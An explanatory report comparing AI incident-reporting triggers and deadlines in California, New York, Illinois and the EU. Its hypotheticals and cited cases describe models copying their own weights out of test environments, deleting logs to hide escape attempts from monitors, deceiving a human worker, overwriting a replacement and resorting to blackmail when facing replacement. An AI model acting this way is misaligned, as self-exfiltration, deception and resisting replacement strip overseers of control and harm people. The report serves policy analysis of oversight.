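# Incident reporting deadlines for AI developers, before and after harm

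## What a duty to report AI incidents consists of

An AI incident reporting duty legally requires a company that develops artificial intelligence to notify a government when something goes seriously wrong with one of its models. California was the first American state to impose one on the developers of the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar acts whose reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own deadlines under its AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice. Such duties are still uncommon elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United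 States and China, has 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 of which record no provision.

Governments want these reports partly so that they can respond to an emergency while it is still going on, the reason the California and New York legislatures both give in the preambles to their acts. They also want to learn from failures, including kinds that no regulator thought to list beforehand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts this benefit first among the advantages of a reporting system.

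### An invented escape, day by day

Suppose a developer is testing a new model on computers that should have no connection to the outside world. On day 0, the model finds a connection and copies its weights to a machine the developer does not control. Weights are the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Staff find the transfer in their logs on day 10. On day 40, the escaped copy disrupts equipment in a factory, a worker is injured, and the developer hears about it the same day.

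When the developer must report to the government depends on the trigger, which is the event that makes a report compulsory under a given law. A pre-harm trigger covers a dangerous event, or a sign of danger, whether or not harm follows, so the escape meets it. A post-harm trigger requires injury to a person or damage to something, and neither happens before day 40. The table gives the last day on which the developer could lawfully report, for each trigger and for two deadlines used in real laws.

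| Trigger | Deadline | Clock starts | Last day to report | Distance from the injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm | 72 hours | Day 10 | Day 13 | 27 days before |
| Pre-harm | 15 days | Day 10 | Day 25 | 15 days before |
| Post-harm | 72 hours | Day 40 | Day 43 | 3 days after |
| Post-harm | 15 days | Day 40 | Day 55 | 15 days after |

Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days under either trigger, while changing the trigger brings it forward by 30 days. With a post-harm trigger, even a one-hour deadline would produce a report only after the harm, on day 40 at the earliest. That would be too late to protect the worker, though it might help the authorities to protect other people from the same copy.

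If the developer had found and deleted the copy on day 30, the escape would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A government with a pre-harm trigger would have known about it by day 13 or day 25, while one with a post-harm trigger would have had no right to a report. The main difficulty with leaving near misses out of a law is that they can only be identified in hindsight. On day 10, nobody could have known whether the escape would cause serious harm.

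The 30-day gap depends on the numbers in the example and can shrink to zero. A pre-harm clock starts when staff notice the event, while a post-harm clock starts once they know about both the event and the harm. If staff had first noticed the escape on day 45, the choice of trigger would have made no difference, because both clocks would have started that day. For a pre-harm report to be due before the injury on day 40, staff must notice the escape by day 24 under a 15-day deadline, or by day 36 under a 72-hour deadline.

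Neither clock counts the ten days before anyone noticed the escape. A 72-hour deadline that ran from the escape would have expired on day 3, before the developer knew there was anything to report, so it is understandable that legislators instead start the clock when the developer has some knowledge of the incident. But a deadline counted this way puts no pressure on a developer to detect incidents quickly, and detection is not always automatic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

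### Who must report

The three state laws place the duty on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later training by the developer. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take more than three years to do this. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

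A developer's size affects the penalty for not reporting more than the duty to report. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to report, but its civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes California's penalty clause, which also limits fines to large developers. A start-up that had trained a frontier model with investors' money would therefore have to report the hypothetical escape once it met a trigger, but would face no fine under either clause for failing to do so.

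### What counts as an incident

What triggers the duty to report depends on how the law defines an incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions in use today fall into two groups. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition many governments borrow, counts an event only if it leads to harm, and the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. In a database, the choice of definition affects what researchers can study, but in a statute it determines whether a company breaks the law by not reporting a near miss.

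The states call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and define it with the same list of four triggers. "Loss of control", a term in that list, ordinarily means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer did not authorise or could not stop. None of the three acts defines the term, so developers have to judge for themselves how far outside those limits a model must act before it counts as loss of control.

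The other term, catastrophic risk, has a long definition, and the wording is practically identical in New York's act, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and in the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must bring it about by one of these routes:

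- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public elsewhere in a similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

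These thresholds are easy to apply and very high. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below both the casualty and damage thresholds. The paper also notes that the phrase "a single incident" provides no way to add up many small harms with a common cause. The invented escape fits the third route, evading control, but it injured one worker, far fewer than 50. A developer would have to argue from what the escaped copy could have done, and reasonable people inside the company might disagree about that.

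### The case for each kind of trigger

Gomez and colleagues argue for requiring reports before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any occurrence of smallpox, however few the cases. They tested different reporting criteria by running ten incidents, some of them structured scenarios, through a decision procedure they designed. One incident was a flaw that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents. The actual harm was modest, at level 2 or 3 on their five-level scale, but an attacker who exploited the flaw could have raised it to level 4 or 5. The incident met only their near-miss criterion. Ten cases chosen by the researchers cannot show how often this happens, but this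 one illustrates how a threshold based on actual harm can exclude an incident that could have been much worse.

The third condition seems to me the most serious of the three for the laws as they stand.

A developer can detect that a model's weights have left its network and never find out what the copy did next, because the damage happens on other people's machines. In the invented case, if the factory never connects its accident with the escaped model, the developer doesn't hear about the worker, and a post-harm reporting deadline never starts to run.

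Defining incidents by their outcome also has an advantage, because the legislature does not have to foresee how they will come about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts this as a strength of reporting systems. A pre-harm trigger has to name the dangerous events in advance, and developers would not have to report a danger that the law failed to list. A vague trigger, on the other hand, can cover too much. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a near miss and an incident among the field's unsolved problems, and they warn that monitoring systems already produce more alerts than staff can comfortably check. A law that made every alert reportable would pass that burden on to the regulator.

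### Clock, deadline, recipient and readers

Laws differ in how certain a developer must be about an incident before the reporting deadline starts to run. California counts from "discovering" the incident. Illinois will count from reasonable belief, when a developer knows enough to think that an incident has occurred without having confirmed it. New York will count from either a determination or a reasonable belief. Under the EU Code, the 15-day clock starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The starting point can matter nearly as much as the length of the deadline. Suppose that the logs from day 10 give staff good reason to think that the model has escaped, but they need until day 20 to confirm it. With a pre-harm trigger and 72 hours to report, the report is due on day 13 if the clock starts at reasonable belief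 and on day 23 if it starts at confirmation.

The states require little in the first report, so a developer may be able to file it within three days even before fully understanding what happened. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and a short plain description, and the developer may file an amended report later. All three acts also require the developer to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This requirement applies only if the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

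A report also needs a recipient. California's developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's will report to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and those in Illinois to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Signatories of the EU Code report to the European AI Office. Older reporting regimes outside AI normally pair a deadline with a named recipient and a penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes this combination in the EU's data protection law, which has a 72-hour deadline, a supervisory authority and fines.

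The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. The public gets an anonymised yearly summary, and California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Trigger and deadline as independent choices

The trigger for a report does not determine the length of its deadline, and American statutes already include all four pairings in the table. Three of the states' four triggers require harm, and the fourth, a model's deception of its own developer, does not. California gives developers 15 days to report under any of them, and New York and Illinois will give 72 hours for the same four triggers from 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governments on their arrangements, likewise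 uses separate criteria for whether a reporting obligation exists and whether reporting covers near misses.

The hypothetical escape would therefore normally become reportable in all three states on day 40, when the injury occurs. The developer would have to report it to California by day 55 and, once their duties are in force, to New York and Illinois by day 43. The states would require an earlier report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that met the remaining trigger. The EU Code would probably require a report much earlier because, as Kodama and Chen set out, it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights. Counting from day 10, that report would be due by day 15.

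The best combination of trigger and deadline depends on how the government plans to use the report. To find an escaped copy, it needs a pre-harm trigger and a short deadline, since 15 days gives the copy a long time to spread. To learn why the test environment failed, investigators can accept the longer deadline, but they need reports of near misses. Nationwide, US law so far provides little support for either purpose. In an explainer of 16 September 2026, CNA found no system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

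## California's 15-day rule and the stricter bill that was vetoed

A year before SB 53, California's Legislature passed a reporting duty for AI developers in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours and before any harm. SB 53 gives developers 15 days and, under three of its four triggers, requires no report until harm has occurred. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dates the Assembly's vote for SB 1047 to 28 August 2024 and the veto to 29 September, exactly a year before Newsom signed SB 53.

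### The reporting clause of SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident", which the final text defined as an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Critical harm meant, in the main, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The increase in risk had to come about in one of these ways:

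- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of the technical or administrative controls on a model;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause a critical harm or materially help to cause one.

A developer could therefore have to file a report even when nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The word "demonstrably" was the main limit on this duty. A completed theft of the model's weights would very likely have qualified, but a failed attempt to log in to the server holding them would probably not have.

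The deadline was 72 hours, according to the summary in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, reports that the 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or reasonably believed one had occurred, and that the report went to the state's Attorney General. The duty also covered modified versions of a model if the developer still controlled them, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In the invented escape, which was discovered on day 10 and injured no one until day 40, SB 1047 would have required a report by day 13.

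Newsom does not seem to have vetoed SB 1047 because of its 72-hour reporting window. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a 16 July hearing, reproduces long passages of his veto message. He objected that the bill applied to the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. None of those passages mentions incident reports. The bill also had many other provisions to oppose, including annual audits and a required means of shutting a model down. Penalties for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the later law, however, counts the 72-hour window among the old bill's most controversial provisions.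 Newsom also wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, which supports reporting before harm if it supports incident reporting at all.

### The four triggers in SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California has required a report of any event that fits one of the four descriptions below. The short names are not in the act. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the act's definitions as codified.

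1. Weights trigger: someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Catastrophic-harm trigger: a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss-of-control trigger: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception trigger: a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

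The weights trigger covers both outside hackers and dishonest employees. It probably also covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company, since the definition doesn't limit who or what does the copying. Any bodily injury is enough, even a broken wrist. Financial loss alone does not meet the trigger, and neither does the theft itself, however dangerous the model. The developer also has to connect the injury to the breach. A thief might remove a model's safeguards and sell it to someone who uses it to plan an attack. The act contains no test for whether injuries in that attack "result" from the theft.

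The wording of the catastrophic-harm trigger allows two readings. The narrower one requires that more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured, or that property losses have passed $1 billion. The broader one counts any harm from a danger that could foreseeably have reached that scale, such as a chemical attack that injured three people but could have killed hundreds. The narrower reading fits the words better, because the definition of catastrophic risk uses those numbers, but a developer facing a near-catastrophe would be unwise to rely on it. The catastrophic-harm trigger is the only harm-based trigger that property damage can meet without an injury. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, notes.

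One injury is again enough to meet the loss-of-control trigger, and property damage does not count. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this trigger as including "major property damage", but the enacted text does not include those words. An earlier draft covered property damage, which may explain the error.

Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm, but its two conditions exclude a great deal. The condition about evaluations exempts behaviour that testers set out to provoke. This is sensible, because having to report every successful safety test would discourage developers from testing. The condition does not exempt everything that happens during a test, though. If a model deceived its developer during an ordinary test of its coding ability, the exemption would not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception.

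The trigger would probably not cover three examples of models evading oversight that the committee's own staff described. In one, GPT-4 told a worker on an online job site that it was a person with poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. In another, a model copied itself over its planned replacement during an experiment. In the third, a Claude 4 model turned to blackmail after being told in a test scenario that engineers would replace it. The trigger would not apply to the first example because GPT-4 deceived a stranger, not its developer. The condition about evaluations probably excludes the other two because researchers constructed both situations to see what the models would do.

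The condition about catastrophic risk requires more judgement. The deception must itself be evidence that the risk of a mass-casualty or billion-dollar event has risen materially, but the act does not specify a baseline. A large developer could use its own risk assessments, since it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A small developer might have no assessment to compare with. In either case the developer makes the first judgement, and if it does not file a report, officials have nothing to check that judgement against.

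### Three events tested against the list

Suppose an attacker copies a developer's weights on 2 March 2026. The security staff find out on 4 March, and nobody has used the copy yet. The weights trigger doesn't apply because no one has been hurt, and no other trigger comes close to applying. The developer doesn't have to send California an incident report unless the copy later injures someone or contributes to a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report by 7 March if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

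Next, suppose a model escapes from its test environment and destroys data at another company, which spends $10 million on repairs. The developer has lost control of the model, but the loss-of-control trigger does not apply because nobody was injured. The damage is also only 1% of the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer therefore doesn't have to report this event either, unless the escape also met the deception trigger. If the same escape had cost the company nothing but given one technician an electric shock that burned his hand, the developer would have had to report it.

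The last example is a model that hides its actions from the software that monitors it. Here the answer depends on what the model was hiding and where:

- In a test that staff built to see whether the model would conceal its actions, the event is not reportable.
- In everyday programming work, where the model deletes a log entry to hide a failed task, the developer has a good argument that catastrophic risk has not materially increased.
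- In everyday work again, where the model deletes log entries that record its attempts to copy its weights to an outside server, the event very probably is reportable, even if every attempt failed.

In the last of these cases, California would receive a true near-miss report, but only because the model was deceptive. If the model had made the same attempts in full view of the monitors, no trigger would apply. This is odd, because the escape attempts are equally dangerous either way, although a model that conceals them is harder to stop.

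### Fifteen days from discovery

A developer must report a qualifying event within 15 days "of discovering the critical safety incident", according to the codified section that Counsel Stack reproduces. The committee's staff shortened this to 15 days "of the incident" in the synopsis of their September analysis. That would be a much stricter rule, because it would also count the time before anyone noticed the incident.

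The act does not define "discover", which leaves the deadline unclear for the harm-based triggers. Injury is part of what makes a model's theft or escape a critical safety incident, so a developer that knows about the theft but not the injury has arguably not discovered the incident. It is less clear whether the developer must also know that the theft led to the injury. Suppose a developer that knows its model was stolen learns on 10 May that a person was hurt in an attack, and confirms on 20 June that the attackers used the model. The report is due on 25 May if discovery means knowing about both events, or on 5 July if it means knowing that they are connected. The earlier date seems too harsh on a developer with no reason to suspect a connection, but the later one lets a developer with strong suspicions wait for proof.

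SB 1047 avoided most of this difficulty because its deadline ran from reasonable belief as well as actual knowledge. SB 53 has no such language. A court might still decide that a company discovered an incident once its staff had strong evidence of it, but the act doesn't require it to. The act also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, and in a large company an engineer may understand what has happened days before a lawyer or an executive does.

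Industry groups complained that the deadline was too rigid. In their September letter, which the committee printed, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote that developers may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovery, and they asked for time to investigate. The act partly addresses this concern because the first report can be short, although it must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later, but this section doesn't require it to, even if it files a report with few details on day 15 and learns the rest of the facts on day 40.

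The deadline binds only developers. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services through the same mechanism at any time. A company that suffered damage from an escaped model could tell the Office before the developer did. This follows a recommendation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. The Office must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

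### The 24-hour rule for imminent danger

If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which can be the police or a public safety agency, depending on the incident. According to the September analysis, this warning is in addition to the ordinary report, so a developer that has called the police must still file with the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

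Wiener agreed to this rule in July 2025, after the committee's staff compared his bill, which allowed 15 days, with one that New York's legislature had recently passed, which allowed 72 hours. In their July analysis, the staff asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General, who was then to receive the reports, could respond quickly to an imminent threat. They proposed a reasonable split that let Wiener keep the 15-day deadline for incidents that were not emergencies. Those reports would still go to the Attorney General, while emergencies would be reported immediately to law enforcement, which could act on them.

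The 24-hour rule is weak because it covers only a "critical safety incident". It shortens the deadline for events that already meet one of the four triggers but adds no new trigger. The staff gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. Under the enacted definitions, that discovery alone would probably not start the 24-hour clock. Nobody has released the weapon, so no harm has resulted from a catastrophic risk, and a model that answers a malicious user's questions has not deceived its developer. The clock would probably not start either if a thief stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the following morning. The rule would not require the developer to call the police in either situation.

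The rule does apply when an incident has already injured someone and is still dangerous. If the escaped copy in the invented case had injured one factory worker and was still disrupting the equipment, the developer would have 24 hours to warn the authorities. Before any injury, the rule could apply through the deception trigger, if a model's deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and the threat to life is imminent, or through the catastrophic-harm trigger, if an incident has so far done catastrophic damage only to property and now threatens lives.

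### How the triggers narrowed between July and September 2025

The July 2025 draft's triggers were much closer to those in SB 1047, but its deadline was not. The table compares that draft, the amendments Wiener accepted at the committee hearing, and the act.

| Provision | Draft of 8 July | Amendments agreed on 16 July | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access, alteration or copying, with or without harm | No change | Only if death or bodily injury results |
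| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or damage to property | No change of substance | Death or injury only |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | No change | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Dangerous capability | Not a trigger | Reportable when a model first reaches the developer's own threshold | Not a trigger |
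| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Imminent danger | No special rule | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

Under the July draft, developers would have had to report the stolen weights, the $10 million escape, and the model that hid a failed programming task. The July amendments would also have required a report when a model first reached a threshold that its developer had set for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk. This requirement, which the final act does not include, would have warned the state before any incident took place. The committee had noticed that Google and OpenAI already published statements about models approaching such thresholds.

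That trigger was gone by September, and the committee gave no reason for dropping it in its list of changes. Between July and September, the Legislature also added a finding to the preamble, which AGORA reproduces, that timely reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The final act therefore gives the emergence of dangerous capabilities as a reason for incident reports, but does not require developers to report when such capabilities emerge.

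The act also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July draft counted harm from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct", and included attacks in which a model only assisted. The act requires a single incident and, for a cyberattack, the absence of meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group used a model to rob many victims over several months, its combined thefts might have exceeded the draft's $1 billion threshold. They would be much less likely to qualify under the act, because no single theft would be large enough and people would be directing the model throughout.

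Not every amendment reduced the duty. As amended, the July version would have applied to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, while the act requires every frontier developer to report, whatever its revenue. But the July version covered all of a large developer's general-purpose models, while the act requires reports only about models above the computing threshold and encourages them about the rest.

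### Who asked for the changes, and why

The words about death and injury were added to the weights trigger on 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener's communications director told the newspaper that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association. Wiener said he could not remember many of the details, and a spokesperson said his staff were unable to say who had made individual edits. The public record therefore does not show who asked for the harm requirement.

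The only official reason for limiting some triggers to events that "actually result in harm" is in the September analysis, which lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Those concerns appear in the July letters. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies called on Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" and argued that a developer could not report incidents in systems it did not control, such as products that other companies had built on its model. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected to including abstract risks such as evasion of human control. In the closest the letters come to arguing for post-harm triggers, it warned that companies could face liability for what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done".

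These objections have some force against the loss-of-control and deception triggers, whose terms are hard to define. They are much weaker against the old weights trigger, because theft of weights is a distinct event inside the developer's own systems, and a security team can usually recognise it without guessing at the consequences. The harm requirement makes the trigger harder to apply, because the developer must now trace what happened after the model left its control. The better criticism of the July wording is that it was too broad, since it covered any unauthorised access, including an employee opening the files of an obsolete model without permission. SB 1047 had avoided that problem by requiring a demonstrable increase in risk, and Wiener could have reused that test.

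Critics argued that developers should report theft early. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of a stolen model could train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, said that theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" because the injuries come afterwards. She thought New York's bill had solved the problem by covering thefts that showed an increased risk of serious harm, but the final act uses California's four triggers instead. Woodside still supported SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. But a harm requirement limits that evidence to failures that end in injury or catastrophe, except in cases of deception. In July, the committee had quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on the value of government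 monitoring in other industries, and the events listed included near misses.

At the hearing on 11 September, the committee's staff noted that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions on the final amendments, which were printed late the previous week. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 57 votes to 7, and the Senate passed it on 13 September by 29 to 8. Anthropic supported the bill and listed the 15-day reports among the requirements that it said would formalise what leading companies already did.

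The 15-day deadline stayed the same throughout. No version of SB 53 in the two committee analyses sets a 72-hour deadline for ordinary reports, so the change from SB 1047 had already happened by July. Industry did not get the extra time it wanted for investigation, and the act has no equivalent of the 60-day period for correcting violations that the Chamber of Commerce and its allies requested.

### What California can still change

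As of November 2026, California was still working out important parts of the system. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to sort incoming incident information among the choices the state makes at the start of implementation. The report also concludes that the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Better sorting can help the Office of Emergency Services act on the reports it gets, but it does not make a developer report stolen weights if the developer has no duty to do so.

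By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of critical safety incident. Only the Legislature could add theft that causes no harm to the list of incidents, or replace "discovering" with reasonable belief.

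Federal rules could change the duty without a new state law. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if it doesn't require reports to the state. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If Congress required developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours and the Office designated that law, a developer that had declared it would follow it would break California law by reporting a theft on day 4, even though SB 53's own triggers would not have required a report.

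## New York and Illinois and their 72-hour deadline

New York's Legislature passed two versions of its reporting duty. The first, in June 2025, required developers to report dangerous events even if no one had been harmed, much as SB 1047 would have done in California. The second, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, uses the four triggers from SB 53, three of which require harm. Both versions set a 72-hour deadline. Illinois enacted the same triggers and deadline in July 2026. From 1 January 2027, both states will require reports sooner than California does, but about the same kinds of event.

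### The law New York passed first

According to Mondaq's legal summary *New York's RAISE Act*, the June 2025 bill (S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly) applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. It also covered smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

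These companies would have had to report every "safety incident". Apart from a catastrophe itself, the term included four kinds of event, provided that the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

- a model behaving autonomously in a way that no user had requested;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a critical failure of the controls on a model;
- unauthorised use of a model.

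Critical harm meant that at least 100 people were killed or seriously injured, or that damage reached $1 billion. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. A developer could meet any of the four triggers in the list before anyone was hurt.

The June text would have required developers to report incidents to the state's Attorney General and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The 72 hours would have started when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred, according to Mondaq.

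Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after the Legislature agreed to rewrite it through a second act, known in New York as a chapter amendment. The amendment, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, repealed and replaced the whole June article. It brought New York's law closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also cut the maximum penalties by a factor of ten. They had been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

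On a literal reading, New York's pre-harm triggers seem to have been in force for eight days in March 2026. The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March, counting from 19 December. Eight days later, Hochul signed the replacement that moved the start to 1 January 2027.

### What developers no longer have to report

The table sets the June triggers beside those in the replacement, as the New York State Legislature enacted it.

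| Event | Text of June 2025 | Text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable with evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Model acting outside its instructions | Reportable with the same evidence | Reportable as loss of control, only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Critical failure of controls | Reportable with the same evidence | Not a trigger |
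| Unauthorised use of a model | Reportable with the same evidence | Not a trigger |
| Deception of the developer | Not listed separately | Reportable without harm, outside a test designed to elicit it, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The theft of weights is the best-known event that the replacement text drops, but it drops others too. Many developers run filters that stop a model from helping users make dangerous pathogens. Suppose a faulty update switches off such a filter on a Friday evening, and staff notice on Monday, after several users have received detailed instructions. Under the June text, this would very likely have been a critical failure of controls with evidence of increased risk, so the developer would have had until Thursday to report it. Under the replacement, the developer would have to report it only if somebody used the instructions and caused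 harm.

A trigger for unauthorised use would have covered a former contractor who kept a working password and used an unreleased model to plan an attack on a power company. The law's current triggers do not cover the planning, and they might not cover the attack either, because the contractor used the model without touching its weights and the developer did not lose control of the model in the ordinary sense. New York might never receive a report unless the damage was catastrophic.

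A model that began probing a stranger's network during a routine coding task would have met the June trigger for unrequested behaviour if the probing showed an increased risk of critical harm. Now the incident qualifies only if the model injures someone or deceives its developer in the way the remaining trigger describes.

The replacement is broader than the June text in a few ways. It binds every frontier developer, including start-ups that spent too little on computing to be covered by the June bill. A loss of control that breaks one person's arm is now reportable even if it gives no sign of a wider danger, whereas the June text required evidence about harm on the scale of 100 casualties. The threshold for catastrophe also fell from at least 100 people to more than 50. But these additions mostly cover events that have already injured someone, and they don't make up for the warnings the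 state lost.

At least one published comparison mixes the two versions. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart by Gluck for the Future of Privacy Forum, states that New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. A9449 does not contain that phrase, and the test resembles the one in the June text. The chart also describes the incident definitions in New York and California as identical, which is correct for the replacement.

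### Determination or reasonable belief

The replacement changed both what triggers a report and when the deadline starts running. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

A determination is a conclusion that someone reaches, for instance when a company's incident committee decides that the model caused an injury. The act does not define the word or specify who has to make the decision. Reasonable belief depends on the facts a developer has learned. If those facts would lead a reasonable person to think that an incident had occurred, the 72 hours have begun, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion.

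A developer usually learns the facts before it reaches a conclusion, so the two starting points can be weeks apart, and the word "or" leaves it unclear which deadline applies. A developer might argue that meeting either deadline is enough, just as a customer who may pay within 30 days of the invoice or within 30 days of delivery can choose the later date. Hochul's signing memo of December 2025 gives the argument some support. It described the agreed deadline as 72 hours from the determination and did not mention reasonable belief, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine that quotes the memo.

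But a right to choose the later date would make the words about reasonable belief almost useless, because a company could always wait for its committee to make a determination. Strangely, a company with strong evidence but no determination would also miss the only deadline then running on the fourth day, and could return to compliance weeks later by holding a meeting.

The opposite reading, that the earlier date sets the deadline, also has a weakness. A company seldom reaches a determination before it has facts that justify a reasonable belief, so the determination would rarely matter. It would still have some use as proof, because the Attorney General can show the date of a company's written conclusion more easily than the day on which scattered evidence became sufficient. On balance, the earlier date seems the better reading, and it is certainly safer for a developer. Gluck also summarises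 New York's rule as 72 hours on a reasonable-belief standard.

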